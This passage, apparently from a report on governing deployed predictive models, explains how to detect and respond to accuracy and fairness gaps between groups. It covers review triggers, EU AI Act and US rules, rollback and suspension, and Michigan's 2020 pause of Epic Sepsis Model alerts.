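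Recalibration can also create a gap between groups if one group is less able to do it. Suppose a new device cuts a model's accuracy to 70% for everyone, and recalibration restores it to 90%. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B recalibrate, average accuracy will be 86% in group A and 80% in group B. Recalibration has helped both groups, so cancelling it would be levelling down. The better response is to find out why people in group B don't finish and make recalibration easier for them, for example by lending them a blood-pressure cuff.

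### Retesting each group

After any change to the device, the season or the personal baselines, staff should retest the model on each group, using new people who resemble the real users. Yfantidou and colleagues found that their models looked less biased on a test set chosen so that majority and minority groups were equally active than on a realistic test set.

Staff should report how many readings the system discarded in each group alongside the error rates. In the atrial fibrillation example, the model seemed to find 90% of cases because the filter had removed many of those it missed. A rise in discarded readings may be the earliest sign that a new sensor works badly for one group, and staff can detect it without waiting for outcomes.

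As in the earlier threshold example, changing one group's threshold is enough if a sensor only reads too low for that group, but not if it no longer distinguishes ill people from healthy ones in that group. The organisation will then need better data or a different sensor. Until it has one, it may have to keep using the old device for the people that device works better for.

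## Who decides when a model must be reviewed, repaired or withdrawn

Once a gap between groups has been measured, someone must decide whether it is too large and what to do about it. Organisations often promise to keep a model "within bounds", but this means little unless they name a measure, a limit, a time to respond and a person with the authority to act. For example, a hospital might require the gap in true-positive rates to stay below 5 percentage points. This rule has a measure and a limit, but no deadline or decision-maker. The hospital could add both by giving the head of its AI committee two weeks after a breach to decide whether staff may keep using the model.

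### Measure, limit, deadline and authority

Whether a model is reviewed can depend on which performance measure is used. Suppose a hospital reviews any model that performs more than 10 points worse for women than for men. The readmission model that Davis and colleagues fitted to veterans' records would pass on accuracy, which was initially 9.6 points higher for women. It would fail on the true-positive rate, which was 13.8 points lower for women. It would pass on how well it ranked patients who returned to hospital above those who didn't, because that score was only 1.9 points lower for women, a difference that chance could explain.

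These results are compatible, probably because the model, like the pneumonia model described earlier, seldom flagged women, who were at lower risk. If a flag leads to a follow-up call, the hospital should use the true-positive rate, because a woman the model misses gets no call.

The limit should depend on how much harm a gap could cause. A 5-point gap may be acceptable in a model that sends appointment reminders but not in one that allocates intensive care. A limit on the gap alone would not detect an equal decline in both groups, so a hospital could add a minimum rate for every group, alongside the decision margin that Ceross and Zhu recommend.

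The deadline matters because a slow committee adds its own delay to the delay in detection. If the committee met every three months, six weeks would pass on average before it considered an alarm.

### What should trigger a review

A scheduled date, a change to the system or a change in the world can trigger a review. Suppose an assessor audits a valuation model every January, and prices in cheap neighbourhoods start to fall behind in April. The annual audit would find the problem nine months later. If the assessor reviewed only new versions of the model, the problem could go unnoticed until the next reassessment, perhaps years away. A rule tied to sale prices could start a review within a few months.

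Liu argues that fairness audits should be timed by changes in the market rather than by the calendar. In Chicago's southern suburbs, assessments became fairer while the assessed values stayed the same, so no new model version or valuation would have prompted an audit. Liu adds that the result of a single audit depends on when and where the auditor looks.

Everyone knows when a calendar review is due, so an organisation can budget for it, a regulator can easily see whether it is late, and nobody can postpone it by disputing whether the market has changed. Calendar reviews can also catch changes that nobody thought to watch for. Reviews after a system change are nearly as easy to enforce if the developer records each version, and they happen while the developer can still hold back a faulty update.

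A review trigger based on changes in the outside world needs more judgement. Someone has to choose what to monitor and how large a change should prompt a review, and an organisation that wants few reviews could deliberately choose measures or thresholds that rarely prompt one. Property sales provide a public record of prices, but a hospital may have nothing comparable for changes in its patients' health. The amount of drift is also a poor guide to unfairness, as Deho and colleagues found.

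These objections don't defeat Liu's argument, but they suggest that a change in the world should prompt a quick check of each group's results rather than an automatic repair. An annual review would remain as a backstop, and each new version would still need its own test.

### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

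One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks to fundamental rights. Article 15(4) requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. It also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after deployment. This last requirement doesn't cover frozen models, although they can cause feedback loops too. Both articles apply from the postponed dates.

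*Article 72* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Under Article 3(25), the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. But Article 72 doesn't specify which result should trigger a review, how often to check the data or how large a gap is acceptable. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, but the 2026 amendments removed its power to make a template binding.

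*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" to the system. Under *Recital 128*, this covers a change that may affect compliance, such as new software architecture, or a change in the system's intended purpose. Changes from automatic learning are exempt if the provider planned them and the original assessment covered them. Article 43 does not require a new assessment when the data drift but the model stays the same.

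Articles 43 and 72 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The two articles therefore probably have little practical effect yet, and there is no enforcement record from which to judge whether the duties work.

Many older systems will remain exempt for longer, because the European Union's amended rules cover a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules therefore create an unfortunate incentive for private lenders, who could avoid these duties by keeping an old model that has become unfair but would become subject to them if they significantly redesigned it to make it fairer.

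The amendments make monitoring easier in one respect. Since July 2026, organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that develop them, may as an exception process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data wouldn't be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The deletion requirement suits a one-off repair better than years of monitoring, which may require them to collect the data again. The permission doesn't oblige organisations that use the systems to check for bias.

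The Act also assigns some responsibility for withdrawal. From the postponed dates, Article 20 will require a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. Article 26 will require an organisation to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that use poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, according to the Act's recital on monitoring. Deciding when a widening gap amounts to such a risk or breach will take judgement, and clear evidence about a small group may take years to gather.

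### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices plan updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, which removes a reason to leave an outdated model unchanged. But having a plan doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to update a model that has become less accurate for one group.

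According to Liu, New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law sets no limit on how much bias the audit may find. A tool that becomes unfair a month after its audit can stay in use for another 11 months before the next one is due.

Colorado's 2024 act called for an impact assessment at deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification to the system. In May 2026 the state replaced it with an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Liu reports that the new act drops the impact assessments and risk-management duties and focuses on notice, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review. These rights may help someone refused a loan to challenge the decision, but they are less useful for detecting drift, because a single applicant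 can't see that a whole group's refusal rate has risen.

Court cases have sometimes led to more specific duties. A 2024 settlement with SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, requires a third party to validate any new score before the company uses it. Liu's account mentions no monitoring after that. Under a 2022 settlement with the US government, Meta had to report to an independent reviewer every four months on whether it met numerical targets, with court oversight until June 2026. This arrangement comes closest to a complete definition of "within bounds", since it set measures, limits and a timetable and named someone to check them. But it applied to only one company, and only after a lawsuit.

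### What to do before a repair is ready

Retraining and testing a model can take months. Meanwhile, an organisation can add human review, restrict where staff use the model, suspend it or return to an earlier version.

If staff review only the people a model flags, they can remove false alarms but can't find anyone the model missed. To find those people, they also have to review some whom the model didn't flag. In the earlier threshold example, staff could keep group B's old threshold and review the 107 extra people whom the lower one would flag. If reviewers can tell which of them have the outcome, they could find the same 26 people as the lower threshold would and spare the other 81 an unnecessary intervention.

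Restricting a model's use makes sense when it still works in some places. Vanderbilt, for example, could have confined its suicide-risk model to the original population. In a 2022 commentary, however, Davis and colleagues noted that the heavier screening workload elsewhere might still be worthwhile. Restricting a model by clinic or device is usually easier to justify than withdrawing it from one demographic group, because withdrawal could deny that group a useful service.

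Returning to an earlier version, or *rollback*, works if the latest update caused the problem. It doesn't help if conditions have changed, because the earlier version has to score the same new patients. Staff need to have kept the old model, its thresholds and the software that prepares its inputs, and they should test it on recent data before switching back. One way is to keep the old version running in the background, producing scores that nobody acts on, so that staff already know how it compares with the current one. Customers of a hosted model may be unable to roll back, since the supplier may have withdrawn the earlier version.

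Whether suspending a model helps depends on how well people would do without it. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors using the model find 80 in group A and 65 in group B, and without it they would find 60 in each. Suspending the model would close the gap, but doctors would miss 20 more patients in group A and 5 more in group B. If doctors working alone would instead find 75 in group B, the model is harming that group, perhaps because doctors trust it too much. Doctors' results from before the hospital introduced the model can help tell these cases apart.

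### The hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses complained that there were too many. The model is a widely used commercial tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) calculated a 43% rise in alerts from data on four health systems. Later accounts often connect the pause with this figure, although it was calculated afterwards.

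The table gives daily averages for the 24 hospitals.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

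The choice of measure affects when a review would have started. A limit of 1,200 alerts a day would have triggered one in the third week after the first COVID-19 case, about when Michigan's nurses were complaining. A limit of 12% of patients setting off alerts would have triggered one a week earlier, because the hospitals were cancelling planned operations and had fewer patients. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, the model mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis, or both.

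Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were accurate, so the pause doesn't prove that the model had failed. The pause was still defensible, because even correct alerts are of little use if staff have no time to respond, and hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, which may need different treatment from severe COVID-19. The study also didn't compare groups of patients, so it provides no evidence of fairness drift.

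Before the pandemic, a hospital that watched only the number of alerts would have had no reason to review the model, despite its serious failings. Alert volume was steady for the two months before the first cases. But in an earlier study of Michigan patients, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis (67%) in 2018 and 2019, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). The study defined sepsis differently from the model's developer.

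The case shows the value of having someone who can act quickly. Michigan had a committee responsible for clinical AI. Its head, Karandeep Singh, says in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, recommends a committee that understands both the system and its clinical use and works with the developer on continuing checks.

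Nurses can notice a sharp rise in alerts within days, but no nurse sees enough patients to notice that a model has begun to miss slightly more people in one group. The committee will usually learn of a fairness problem from an uncertain statistic, and in 2022 Davis and colleagues reported that hospitals still lacked guidance on whether and when to pause a model for unfairness. A hospital can at least decide in advance who may suspend a model, even one whose licence forbids local repairs. It could let a senior clinician on duty suspend the model immediately, and require the committee to review results for each group before approving a restart. It should also tell staff what to do while the model is off, and explain what has changed before they start relying on it again.
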